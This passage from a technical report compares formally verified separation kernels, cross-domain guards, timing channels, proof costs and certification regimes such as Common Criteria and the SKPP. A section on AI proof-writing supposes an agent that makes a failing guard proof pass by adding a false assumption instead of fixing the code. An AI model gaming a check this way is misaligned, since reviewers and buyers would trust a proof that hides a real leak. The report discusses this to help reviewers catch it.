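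- The kernel copies data from LOW's private memory to HIGH's at each switch. This removed the channel, but with an overhead of about 19–34% per page.
- The designer reserves some cache colours for shared memory. A typical Arm board has only 16, so this wastes much of the cache.
- The kernel reads all the shared data at each switch to put the cache into a known condition, as Ge and colleagues' kernel did. This still leaked with larger buffers, because the cache discards data unpredictably.

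Sethu concluded that a faster method would need new hardware or a different way of dividing the cache. Cheshire's cache offers both, since the kernel can put the shared memory in a separate partition and flush only that partition.

Signals between domains can also leak information through timing. When LOW signals HIGH, the kernel writes to HIGH's memory on LOW's behalf, and the time this takes depends on what HIGH has left in its part of the cache. Making every signal take the same time would hide this variation, but the kernel also accesses different addresses depending on whether HIGH is ready, which leaves traces in the inner cache. Buckley and colleagues expected seL4 to need a separate kind of signal for one-way links, and Sethu has since designed and tested one.

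Proving such links secure will require a more precise policy. seL4's existing theorem lets HIGH learn anything about LOW if LOW may send to HIGH. The policy for a time-protected link must permit the message but prevent HIGH from learning about LOW's other work through the traces it leaves in the cache. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues) provides a definition that can make this distinction, but nobody has yet proved that seL4's new mechanisms satisfy it.

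### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

The Pump, an older device, allows some information to flow back from the receiver to the sender but limits how much. Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed it in 1993. It sits between a low sender and a high receiver, stores each message from the sender, acknowledges it, and passes it on to the receiver.

With an ordinary buffer, a slow receiver on the high side eventually delays every acknowledgement directly, so it can signal with each message. The Pump instead delays each acknowledgement by a random amount, whose average follows a moving average of the receiver's recent response times. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver does, which stops the buffer from overflowing, but the sender cannot measure any individual response time.

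Suppose the average covers the last 100 messages. A high-side receiver that delays one message by 100 milliseconds raises the average by only 1 millisecond, which the random variation hides. To send a clear signal, it has to slow down many messages in a row, so it can send roughly one signal per 100 messages instead of one per message. A longer average would reduce the leak further but make the link slower to adapt.

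### Faults, malicious chips and tampering

All these defences depend on the hardware working as its designers intended. Buckley and colleagues exclude channels through temperature, power use, radio emissions and sound, which usually require an attacker to be nearby. However, software alone can exploit some physical effects. In many memory chips, reading certain rows of cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2015, Google researchers used it to take control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary program.

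On seL4, a hostile program in HIGH might flip a bit in the tables that define its memory access and gain access to GUARD's memory. The integrity theorem would not rule out this attack, because it assumes that memory keeps whatever the processor last wrote there. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, which makes the attack harder.

An attacker with physical access to the device can briefly lower its supply voltage, which can make the processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that rejects a track. The attacker could also replace the memory chip that holds the verified software. Protection against these attacks has to come from locks, seals, and sensors that erase the device's keys when someone opens the case.

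A malicious chip is harder to detect. Someone at the design company or the factory could add a circuit that turns off memory protection when a secret 64-bit number appears in a register. Testers trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it. Formal verification of the chip's design could reveal a circuit added by a designer, but not one added later at the factory.

These problems strengthen the case for Rushby's starting point, a separate computer for each component. If HIGH, GUARD and LOW have their own processors and memory chips, HIGH cannot signal through a shared cache or use Rowhammer on GUARD's memory. Turnstile already puts its network software on separate computers. GUARD can also be a simple circuit without a cache, like the hardware guard that Hardin and Slind designed.

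Separate hardware does not stop HIGH from signalling with the timing of its messages. If HIGH can choose the millisecond in which it sends one track each second, and GUARD passes the track on at once, the timing carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits per second. GUARD can instead release one message per second on a fixed schedule and repeat the previous track if no new one has arrived. LOW can then detect at most whether HIGH sent a new track, which is one bit per second.

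Separate boards cost more, take up more space and give an attacker more parts to tamper with. But they let a buyer put two guards from different manufacturers in series, so that a malicious chip in one guard could not release a forbidden track unless the other guard failed too.

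## What proofs cost and which defects they prevent

The price of a proof is harder to find than the price of a second guard or a separate board, because few projects record how many hours they spend on formal work or which defects it uncovers. Two exceptions are seL4 and LOCK, an American secure operating system of the late 1980s.

### The bill for seL4

Klein and colleagues estimate that designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years and that proving its functional correctness took 20.5. About nine of those person-years went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The abstract specification took four person-months to write.

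Later proofs took less effort because they built on this one. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. The confidentiality proof took 40.7, nearly half of which went into removing nondeterminism from the specification. Checking the compiled kernel against the C code took about two person-years.

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. They compare this with an "industry rule-of-thumb" of $1,000 per line for a product evaluated at EAL6, a level that requires no proof about code. They cite no source for the rule of thumb, and in a footnote they correct their 2009 paper, which had printed it as $10,000.

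The two figures also do not cover the same work. The security proofs add $78 per line, and the remaining proofs would bring the total to roughly $500. A certified product also needs manuals, extensive testing and an evaluation, and it is unclear which of these the $1,000 includes. The figures are good evidence that a government or a large company could afford to prove a small kernel, but weak evidence that proof is cheaper than certification.

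### A kernel that nobody had designed for proof

Klein and colleagues expected that a team using their methods could build a new kernel and prove it correct in eight person-years, at $127 per line. *Separation Kernel Verification* (Sanán, Butterfield and Hinchey, 2014) describes a feasibility study, commissioned by the European Space Agency, on verifying an existing kernel.

The researchers wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL and tried to connect it to XtratuM, an open-source separation kernel with more than 10,000 lines of C. They used the seL4 project's tool for reading C into Isabelle, which doesn't accept some C features that XtratuM used, such as pointers to local variables. They found 14 incompatibilities and rewrote code to get around them, so they would also have to show that the rewritten kernel behaved like the original.

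XtratuM's code also organised information differently from the specification, often splitting one table into several arrays for speed. The researchers modelled the kernel's data and its scheduler and explored some proofs, but they expected a complete verification to take several years. seL4's programmers had avoided this mismatch by writing the C from a detailed design that was part of the proof.

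### Where LOCK's hours went

LOCK's developers were aiming for Class A1, the American grade that GEMSOS had reached. Government contract rules required them to log their hours by task, so Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, could calculate how much labor the formal methods took. The developers spent 64,448 hours writing the trusted software and another 37,581 on formal specifications, proofs, and comparing specifications with code, so formal work added 58% to the labor. Reaching A1 would have cost more, since these hours don't cover a completed evaluation, which the company could not afford to risk.

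LOCK's formal work took about 21 person-years, at 1,800 hours per person-year, almost the same as seL4's correctness proof. Yet LOCK's trusted software was more than ten times as large as seL4. The LOCK team could cover so much code because it proved much less about that code. It proved properties of a specification of the software's interface, and compared that specification with the C code for only the data structures and two of the services.

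| Work | Size of code | Formal effort | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCK | 115,887 C statements | 37,581 hours (about 21 person-years) | The interface design obeys a multilevel security policy |
| seL4, functional correctness | about 10,000 lines of C | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| seL4, security | same code | 4.1 person-years | Integrity and confidentiality |
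| seL4, binary correctness | same code | about 2 person-years | The machine code matches the C code |
| XtratuM | over 10,000 lines of C | no total published; "several years" expected for a full proof | None completed; partial model of the code |

The LOCK team found 68% of the flaws in its multilevel security through formal work, which took 47% of the hours spent finding flaws. Writing the formal specifications and proving them each exposed 25% of the flaws. Testing took 34% of the hours and exposed 11% of the flaws. Smith cautions that LOCK's testing was limited. When the company later tested every combination of security levels, it found many flaws of the same kind.

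### When the proof is about the wrong property

The company turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which carried email between unclassified and Secret networks. Users on the Secret side had to review each message before sending it. Like the ACCAT Guard, the Standard Mail Guard had to bypass the multilevel policy of the system beneath it, which was the policy the LOCK proofs covered. Smith writes that this bypass made the formal analysis irrelevant, until later releases added the guard's own rules to the policy.

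During one 90-day period, the company found about 205 flaws in the mail guard, only 24 of which concerned multilevel security. The formal assurance team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19% of the total, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Most of the other flaws were unrelated to the properties the team was studying, but customers still needed them fixed. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, while the heavily tested mail guard could run for weeks without crashing. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, compares formal assurance to a drug-sniffing dog because it finds the kinds of flaws it looks for and misses others.

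This is a reason to fund the track guard's specification first. A proof that GUARD removes the sensor name would not have exposed a guard that stops responding after 10,000 tracks, unless the specification also required it to keep running.

### The price of a change

A verified kernel also costs more to modify, because engineers have to repair every proof that a change breaks. The amount depends less on how much code changes than on how many other parts of the kernel rely on it. Klein and colleagues give four examples:

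- A small local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.
- A system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify.
- Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces took several person-months to add and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new kind of capability, used once and then deleted, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke facts that proofs all over the kernel depended on.

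Some improvements are therefore not worth verifying. In 2014, the verified fast path for messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The gap is small in absolute terms. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but they expected diminishing returns from doing so for each new processor.

The work required for verification is also why so many seL4 configurations have incomplete proofs. A supplier who needs virtual machines on a particular x86 server can enable them in an afternoon, but extending the proofs to that configuration might take years.

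### Bugs found while proving seL4

Before the main work on the C proof began, students had used seL4 in several projects and other programmers had started moving it to x86 processors. They found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification team then found another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or a change made in one place and forgotten in another. The Arm interrupt controller, for instance, returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code compared the result with zero. Many of these mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

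These numbers are too favorable to proof over testing, since the testing came from a few student projects rather than a professional test campaign. The earlier proof about the kernel's design is better evidence. Programmers had tested that design fairly well by running programs on it in a simulator, but the team still found a surprising number of plain typing errors, as well as deeper faults such as missing checks on input from user programs.

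The later proofs found fewer faults in the code. The team found a few defects in the fast path that occurred only in rare cases, and fixing them slowed it from 224 cycles to 259 until further optimisation brought the count down again. The confidentiality proof uncovered many unwanted channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Apart from a change to the scheduler, the fixes were restrictions on how designers may configure the kernel. The researchers found no genuine compiler errors when they checked the machine code.

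### Attacking a helicopter in flight

Fewer bugs do not necessarily make a system harder to attack. DARPA tested resistance to attack more directly in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which handles navigation and communication with the ground. It illustrates the method with a small research quadcopter that has the same overall design. Originally, one large program on Linux did everything. The engineers first put that program in a virtual machine on seL4, then divided it among several partitions with narrow connections. Finally, they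 rewrote the most important parts to run without Linux, leaving only the camera software in a virtual machine. In the quadcopter, a small cryptographic component checks that each command comes from the ground station, and no other partition can send commands to the computer that flies the aircraft.

In February 2017 the attackers tried again, this time with the helicopter in the air and a safety pilot on board. They had all the code and documentation and could see all external communication. The organisers also gave them full control of Linux in the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. A second attack came from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

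This is strong evidence for the design, because the attackers started with access that a real enemy would first have to gain. It is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs. Between 2013 and 2017 the engineers changed the architecture, the kernel and the programming language of key components all at once, and an unverified microkernel with the same partitions might also have contained the attack. At the time, seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs did not cover kernels that run virtual machines, so only a functional correctness proof supported the camera's isolation.

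The exercise also differed from a guard's task because its main goal was to stop outsiders from controlling the aircraft, whereas a guard must stop malicious software on HIGH from leaking secrets. The security analysis of the quadcopter assumed sound cryptography and excluded radio jamming and attempts to overwhelm the radio link, and seL4's proofs excluded timing channels. Passing such a test does not rule out a leak of a few bits per second through a helicopter's cache.

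The developers claim that engineers can now build systems of this kind for less than traditional testing costs. That is plausible for a team that reuses seL4 without paying for its proofs again, and Boeing's own staff indeed did most of the re-engineering. The claim would not apply to a team that had to verify a new kernel or a complicated guard.

### Defects just outside the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system lets several servers keep consistent copies of the same data. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

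| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, a tool could accept an incorrect program |

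None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs had many of them. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result fits the experience with LOCK, where the proofs worked for the parts they covered and problems arose in adjacent parts.

The connecting code and similar interface components typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A guard's designer could test the assumptions about seL4's `Recv` call in the same way until the missing proof is finished.

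seL4's own release notes show a similar pattern. The table lists the security defects described in the notes for version 13.0.0 from seL4 (2024), version 14.0.0 from seL4 (2025), and version 16.0.0 from the seL4 Foundation.

| Version | Defect | Possible result | Position relative to the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Faulty handling of interrupts for virtual CPUs on multicore Arm | System crash | Unverified configuration |
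| 14.0.0 | Faulty records of virtual CPUs on x86 | System crash | Unverified configuration; present since version 4.0.0 |
| 16.0.0 | Faulty recovery when a 64-bit x86 virtual machine fails to start running | Attacker's code runs inside the kernel | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Missing check before cache operations on 32-bit Arm | System crash | Assumed correct, including in verified configurations |
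| 16.0.0 | Register not saved properly between Arm virtual machines | One virtual machine corrupts a value in another | Assumed correct, including in verified configurations |

The third defect could have let an attacker who controlled both HIGH's operating system and the program managing its virtual machine take over the kernel, and with it GUARD, completely defeating a cross-domain system. Advertising the product as "built on a formally verified kernel" would have misled customers, because seL4 had been verified but not in the configuration they had bought.

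Extending the proofs removes such defects. Ryan Barry found a fault in the handling of a virtual machine's timer while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, though another engineer found it independently. Work on the proofs for the real-time configuration revealed several of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0.

### Reading a clean record

seL4's list of defects might look worse than the record of a commercial guard with no published vulnerabilities. But seL4's code is public, and its developers announce what they fix. Few outsiders can obtain a military guard or read its code, and a government that finds a flaw in one has good reason to keep quiet about it.

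Suppose a guard has one serious flaw and each competent reviewer has an independent 5% chance of finding it. The chance that nobody has found the flaw is 0.95³, or about 86%, after three reviewers, and about 0.6% after 100. An empty list of vulnerabilities is therefore very little evidence of security after three reviewers, but considerable evidence after 100.

A buyer should therefore ask who searched for defects, for how long, and with what access. Those details are available for both the 2017 helicopter test and the eight-month study of distributed systems.

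### AI as a bug-finder

AI is making code review much cheaper. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) credits tools including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak with finding Fragnesia, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of any major version of Linux. At the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, said that AI reports about code were mostly an annoyance in early 2025 but were revealing critical vulnerabilities a year later.

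People now struggle to keep up with the results. According to InfoQ (2026), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code to search Linux and had several hundred crashes he had not had time to check. He was withholding them from Linux's maintainers until he could confirm them. Another programmer estimated that fewer than 20% of the reports from similar work with Claude Opus 4.6 were false alarms. Models can also filter the reports by trying to reproduce each crash and discarding those they cannot reproduce.

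For a cross-domain system, this makes it safer to assume that an attacker will take over the Linux systems in HIGH and LOW, so a kernel that contains the damage becomes more valuable. The attacker can also use the same tools on whatever the proofs leave out, such as drivers, start-up code and unverified configurations. A supplier can search these parts first without publishing its code, which partly solves the problem of having too few reviewers. But a hundred searches by one model are worth less than reviews by a hundred independent people, because the model may miss the same flaw every time.

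### AI as a proof-writer

Proof is an unusually good task for an AI model because Isabelle checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model. A wrong attempt wastes computing time, but Isabelle does not accept it as a proof. With ordinary code, someone still has to check that the model's work is correct.

DARPA's PROVERS programme is building tools that use this. Collins Aerospace leads one of its projects, INSPECTA, in which AI agents work with HAMR, the tool that generates systems for seL4 from a design model. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University explained how this works at the 2026 summit. Each component has a contract, which states what the component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. The agents can draft the design, the contracts and the code, then run the tests and verification tools. At set points, people decide which properties the system needs,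 check that the contracts express them, and audit the work.

Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 told the same meeting that AI was rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt. Neither his abstract nor Hatcliff's gives a success rate or the hours saved, so any savings from AI cannot be compared with the 11 person-years that seL4's own proofs took.

The breakdown of effort on seL4 suggests that savings would come from the seL4-specific proofs, which took people about 33 times as long as the abstract specification. If models wrote the proofs and repaired them after each change, the project could verify many more configurations. That would address the first three defects in the table of seL4's releases. It would not by itself address the last two, which arose from false assumptions about code outside the proof.

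### What people would still have to check

Suppose an agent has to prove that GUARD never releases a sensor name. The proof fails because GUARD checks tracks in `inbox`, where HIGH can still change them. The agent could make GUARD check a private copy, or assume that HIGH doesn't change `inbox` while GUARD is working. Isabelle would accept either proof, but the guard would still leak if the agent only added the assumption.

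People who write proofs by hand often notice bad assumptions because they work with them for months. The LOCK team found as many security flaws while writing specifications as while proving them. A company that lets a model write the specification, the code and the proof may lose that benefit, and its reviewers would have to look for bad assumptions deliberately. They would need a short list of everything the theorem assumes and a record of each assumption the model added or changed.

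Reviewers can also test a specification before anyone proves anything about it. For the track guard, they could write down the correct output for a few hundred tracks, including some with missing fields or two sensor names, and compare it with what the specification produces. They could then break the guard on purpose, for instance by making it skip the rounding of positions, and see whether the proof fails. If it still succeeds, the specification is missing a requirement.

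The proof checker can also have faults. Fonseca and colleagues found conditions under which a verification tool accepted incorrect programs, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts is more likely than a person to trigger such a fault by chance. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written checker would catch many of these cases, but it would not reveal a false assumption about HIGH.

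## What certifiers require and what credit they give for proofs

At EAL6 and EAL7, the two highest Common Criteria levels, evaluators must examine the developer's proofs and look for false assumptions behind them. Even EAL7 requires proofs only about descriptions of a product, and there is no higher level for a developer who has proved the source code correct.

### Where formal work enters an evaluation

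The developer of a separation kernel describes it in increasing detail:

- The security policy model defines separation, for example as intransitive noninterference, and includes a proof that the modelled behaviour has that property.
- The functional specification describes every interface, such as a system call, with its parameters, effects and error messages.
- The design divides the kernel into large subsystems and smaller modules.
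- The implementation is the source code, or a circuit description if the product is hardware.

The developer must also show that these descriptions agree with one another. Version 2.3 of the Common Criteria treated this correspondence as a separate topic. Version 3.1 made it part of the requirements for the functional specification, the design and the implementation, according to Common Criteria's *Guide for the Transition from CC v2.3 to CC v3.1 for ADV*.

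*Target of Evaluation's Security Policies Formal Modelling* (2008), published by DCSSI, then the French certification authority, explains how to check a policy model. The developer submits the model, the proof, and a justification of the tools. The evaluators look up known pitfalls of the method, such as ways to introduce a paradox by accident, then test the proof with the developer's tools. They also examine every "hypothesis", meaning anything the proof assumes, including assumptions hidden in how the developer built the model.

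The hypotheses must not contradict one another. Suppose one hypothesis in a model of the track system is that `inbox` is empty at start-up, and another is that it always contains a track. A prover can derive anything from that contradiction, including that GUARD never leaks a sensor name. Isabelle would accept the proof, so people have to find the conflict.

The hardest question is what the model should cover. Under version 3.1, developers choose which policies to model, and DCSSI noted that no criterion allowed evaluators to object to the choice. A kernel developer could model memory protection and leave out information flow. The choice matters, as LOCK's developers found when their mail guard had to bypass the policy they had proved.

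France therefore told its evaluators to write an ideal list of properties and compare it with the developer's. The certification authority could fail a model that fell short of models it had already accepted. It could also accept a weaker model on economic grounds if the developer promised to do more next time. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) lists the formal policy model among the 2022 changes to the Common Criteria, so newer evaluations may handle this differently.

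Version 3.1 also requires a proof that the product cannot reach an insecure state. This requirement suits an invariant, such as the condition that no track in `outbox` contains a sensor name. It suits confidentiality less well, because confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs. An evaluator therefore has to read the requirement loosely to accept a noninterference theorem.

### What EAL6 and EAL7 add

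The table shows the main differences between the top three levels in Common Criteria (2022).

| | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy model | not required | formal, with a proof | formal, with a proof |
| Functional specification | semiformal | semiformal | semiformal, plus a formal version |
| Design | semiformal | semiformal, in more detail | as EAL6, plus a formal description of the subsystems |
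| Source code | supplied | completely mapped to the design | completely mapped to the design |
| Evaluators' repetition of the developer's tests | a sample | a sample | all of them |
| Attacker the product must resist | moderate | high | high |

At EAL7, the developer must specify the subsystems formally and prove that they correctly refine the functional specification. Common Criteria (2012) requires only semiformal descriptions of the modules inside each subsystem, and people have to compare those descriptions with the code. A kernel could therefore reach EAL7 with a mistake in its C code that a refinement proof of the code would have exposed.

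The reason is probably practical. Evaluation levels have to work for many kinds of product, and version 3.1 appeared in 2006, three years before the proof of seL4's C code. According to the 2022 edition, even EAL7 as it stands is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. The requirements are still being revised, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of the part that defines them.

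### What the SKPP demanded in 2007

The SKPP, the American protection profile for separation kernels, required less formal design work than EAL7 but much more evidence about everything around the kernel. Work on it began in 2003 at the NSA's request. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, explain their choices in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010). They started with the EAL6 requirements, added some from EAL7, such as source-level tests, and wrote new ones for matters that the Common Criteria neglected, especially hardware and start-up. A product could satisfy EAL7 but not qualify as High Robustness if its evaluation left out the hardware.

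The profile itself is the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). The formal evidence consisted of a policy model, a formal version of the functional specification, and a proof connecting them. The design could be semiformal. Other requirements dealt with problems that a proof about the kernel leaves open:

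- A configuration tool had to convert the permitted flows between a readable form and the machine's form, in both directions, without changing their meaning. A reviewer could then check what the machine would actually load.
- The start-up code had to verify the kernel's integrity and stop the machine if anything went wrong.
- The developer had to protect each delivery with a digital signature or a keyed checksum and send the keys by a separate route.
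- NSA staff had to check the developer's covert-channel analysis and carry out their own penetration tests.

The requirements for bought-in hardware were especially broad. The developer had to explain how each type of component could affect security and specify every interface of the platform, including those the kernel did not use, because an attacker may be able to use them.

The kernel's flow rules changed late in the project. The profile has one table of rules for partitions and a more detailed one for individual programs. In the original version, a flow needed permission from both:

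```
allowed = (partition rule permits it) and (program rule permits it)
```

The final version let a customer's configuration switch either policy off. If the partition policy is off, a rule for a specific program overrides the partition table. Suppose the table forbids LOW to read HIGH's memory, but a rule lets one program in LOW read one block of it. The original version would block the read, but the final version could allow it. A proof that the kernel enforces its policy would hold in both cases, but a reviewer who read only the partition table would miss the flow. Levin and colleagues suggest that vendors make the original, stricter rule the default.

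Levin and colleagues also asked NIAP why the INTEGRITY-178B certificate was labeled "EAL6+" when the profile claimed no level. NIAP replied that the product's security target covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. The researchers were not satisfied, because nobody had published a method for converting the profile's new requirements into a level.

### Why the NSA withdrew it

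The NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011, four years after issuing it. The agency cited difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when evaluators applied the profile to "complex commodity platforms". It referred readers to its 2010 paper, *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*, for its detailed reasoning.

The first evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B took more than three years and covered one version of the kernel on one model of card. An ordinary workstation has many more components, including graphics hardware, network chips and firmware from several manufacturers. These manufacturers may not publish the specifications that the SKPP required. They can also replace a component before such a long evaluation is finished, and the existing evidence may then no longer apply.

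The NSA also concluded that a conforming kernel gave too little confidence in the system around it. According to Aviation Today, the agency stopped supporting the certification of operating systems in general and decided to focus on evidence about each complete system in its setting. The NSA still called separation kernels and least-privilege designs "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and advised developers to keep consulting the SKPP.

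NSA had taken a similar view before the profile existed. Its *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005) describes four situations and recommends how robust the kernel should be in the first three. In the table, TS means Top Secret and SCI is intelligence information with extra access controls.

| Scenario | Data on the computer | Network connections | Kernel recommended | Covert-channel analysis |
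|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unclassified to Secret | limited | Medium Robustness | not necessary |
| B | Unclassified to TS | limited | High Robustness | systematic, with a focus on cryptographic data |
| C | Unclassified to Secret | unclassified and Secret networks | High Robustness | systematic |
| D | Unclassified to TS/SCI | unclassified, Secret and TS/SCI networks | none; redesign the system | – |

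Scenario C resembles the track system and includes sanitised data for a coalition network. The NSA judged that scenario D would require assurance beyond High Robustness, which would probably be impractical. A certified kernel was therefore not meant to justify every connection between networks.

The same guidance required evaluators to examine any device with direct memory access as thoroughly as they examined the kernel. It allowed a cache only if the cache had been on during the evaluation. A customer who turned on INTEGRITY-178B's second-level cache would have broken this rule.

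None of the stated reasons for the withdrawal is a fault in formal methods. Proofs about code might make assurance easier to maintain, because Isabelle can recheck every proof after a change, whereas people have to reread a model and its code. But someone still has to repair the proofs that fail. More importantly, most of a commodity workstation's complexity is in its hardware, which kernel proofs assume to be correct.

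### The dispute over an old certificate

In 2020, as aviation regulators were preparing security rules for aircraft, Green Hills and SYSGO, the German maker of the competing PikeOS, disagreed about how much the INTEGRITY-178B certificate still mattered. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills told Aviation Today that products certified at EAL5 or higher had a head start on one of the relevant standards, and that the SKPP was much stricter than that standard.

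Markus Jastroch of SYSGO objected that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained any SKPP certificate since 2011, so the certified products would still contain any vulnerabilities discovered since then. Jaenicke conceded that this was technically correct but called it irrelevant. He said Green Hills based newer versions on the certified code and gave customers up-to-date evidence at the SKPP's level. He added that the public list of known vulnerabilities had no entries for the kernel.

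Jastroch's argument is stronger for a buyer who has only the public certificate. An empty list of vulnerabilities is weak evidence of security unless many capable people have searched for them. Green Hills' newer evidence could be excellent, but the old certificate does not cover it, so a buyer would need access to it and someone qualified to judge it.

A theorem about unchanged code remains valid, but one of its assumptions may turn out to be false. Evaluators in 2011, for example, could not have considered the Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018. In 2019, the countries that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates set a five-year limit on them. SYSGO said that it continually renewed its certificates with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). This is sensible, though it is also a selling point for SYSGO.

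### European kernels and their certificates

The formal work on PikeOS came from EURO-MILS, the European project for which Verbeek and Schmaltz built their model of a separation kernel. Their proof is useful evidence about PikeOS's design, but it does not cover the PikeOS source code, and someone has to show that PikeOS fits the model.

European researchers later drafted a new protection profile for separation kernels, with additional modules. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* describes how they asked kernel makers, system integrators and certification bodies whether it suited their needs. A modular profile could ease one of the SKPP's difficulties if developers could choose modules for their kind of product.

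In April 2026, L4Re, another separation kernel developed in Germany, received a certificate at EAL4+. The plus sign means that the developer met some requirements beyond the standard list for EAL4. These additions need not involve proofs, and EAL4 itself requires no formal model. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that developers can probably afford to apply to an existing product line. EAL4 requires resistance to weaker attackers than EAL5 does.

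A buyer therefore cannot rank PikeOS, L4Re and seL4 by assurance level alone. An EAL4+ certificate shows that independent evaluators examined a particular product, its tests and its delivery. seL4's theorems give much stronger evidence about the kernel's code, but only for certain configurations, and they do not cover testing or delivery.

In the United States, cross-domain systems must also meet the NSA's "Raise the Bar" requirements. A kernel's Common Criteria rating does not determine what credit a proof would earn under those requirements, so a supplier would be wise to ask the NSA before paying for a proof.

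### Formal verification in the Cyber Resilience Act standard

The European Union is about to include proofs in its rules for ordinary commercial products. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing 41 accompanying standards, and authorities will presume that a product following the relevant one complies with the Act.

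One of these standards, EN 304 626, covers operating systems. For each requirement, it lists "mitigations", or ways to meet it. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that formal verification was originally missing from the draft. A company with a verified kernel would have received no credit for its proofs and would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that searches the source code for memory errors.

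Andronick proposed three mitigations, in which the developer uses formal verification to establish functional correctness, integrity or confidentiality. The standard's editors accepted all three. The standard was unfinished when the abstract was written, but nobody had asked for changes to these parts.

The change makes technical sense because seL4's functional correctness theorem already rules out buffer overflows in the verified C code, so a tool that searches for some of them adds little. Such a tool could still help with the start-up code, which the current proof does not cover. Authorities will have to check that the product uses a verified configuration. Otherwise a manufacturer could claim the credit for an x86 kernel with virtual machines, to which the proofs do not apply.

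The mitigations appear to be optional for developers. They concern market access, not permission to connect classified networks, but they still give a company a commercial reason to pay for a proof.

### Is certification stuck?

A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit discussed why certifiers rarely require formal verification. Its abstract describes a deadlock in which companies will not invest in the technology without a market, the market will not grow unless authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require it until it matures.

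According to the abstract, regulators who replace an established requirement with a newer one take on more responsibility for consequences they cannot yet foresee, and there must be enough tools, training and qualified people for companies to comply. The French instructions require evaluators to understand the proof method, test the proof and judge every hypothesis. Few laboratories are likely to have staff who can do this for a kernel with hundreds of thousands of lines of proof.

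The SKPP shows the risk of relying on a mandate. The US government required formal evidence for a whole class of product, but no competitive market developed before the NSA withdrew the requirement. In 2020, Green Hills could still describe INTEGRITY-178 as the only operating system certified to the profile. The profile's other requirements, such as those for hardware, were partly to blame, so its history does not show that a mandate limited to proofs would also fail.

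Authorities can also give credit for proofs without requiring them, as the Cyber Resilience Act standard would. Another precedent is DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation industry's guidance for certifying software, which Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, one of the panellists, helped write. Optional credit lets developers who cannot use proofs keep the established route, and lets evaluators gain experience on a few products first. Regulators' caution is a good reason not to require proofs of everyone, but it does little to justify making a developer with a sound proof repeat the same work by hand.

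### Which evaluation steps a proof can replace

Evaluators can give optional credit for a proof only if they know which steps it covers. The table compares the steps of an EAL7 evaluation with seL4's proofs, assuming a configuration that has all of these proofs.

| Evaluation step | What seL4's proofs contribute | Effect on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy model | Integrity and confidentiality theorems | Could replace a separate model |
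| Functional specification | Formal description of what every kernel call does | Could replace the formal version; the readable version still needs review |
| Formal design | Refinement from the specification to the C code | Exceeds the required proof, but the developer must still describe subsystems and modules |
| Mapping from design to code | Functional correctness | Could replace most manual comparison; assembly and start-up code remain |
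| Review of the compiled program | Binary correctness | Strengthened |
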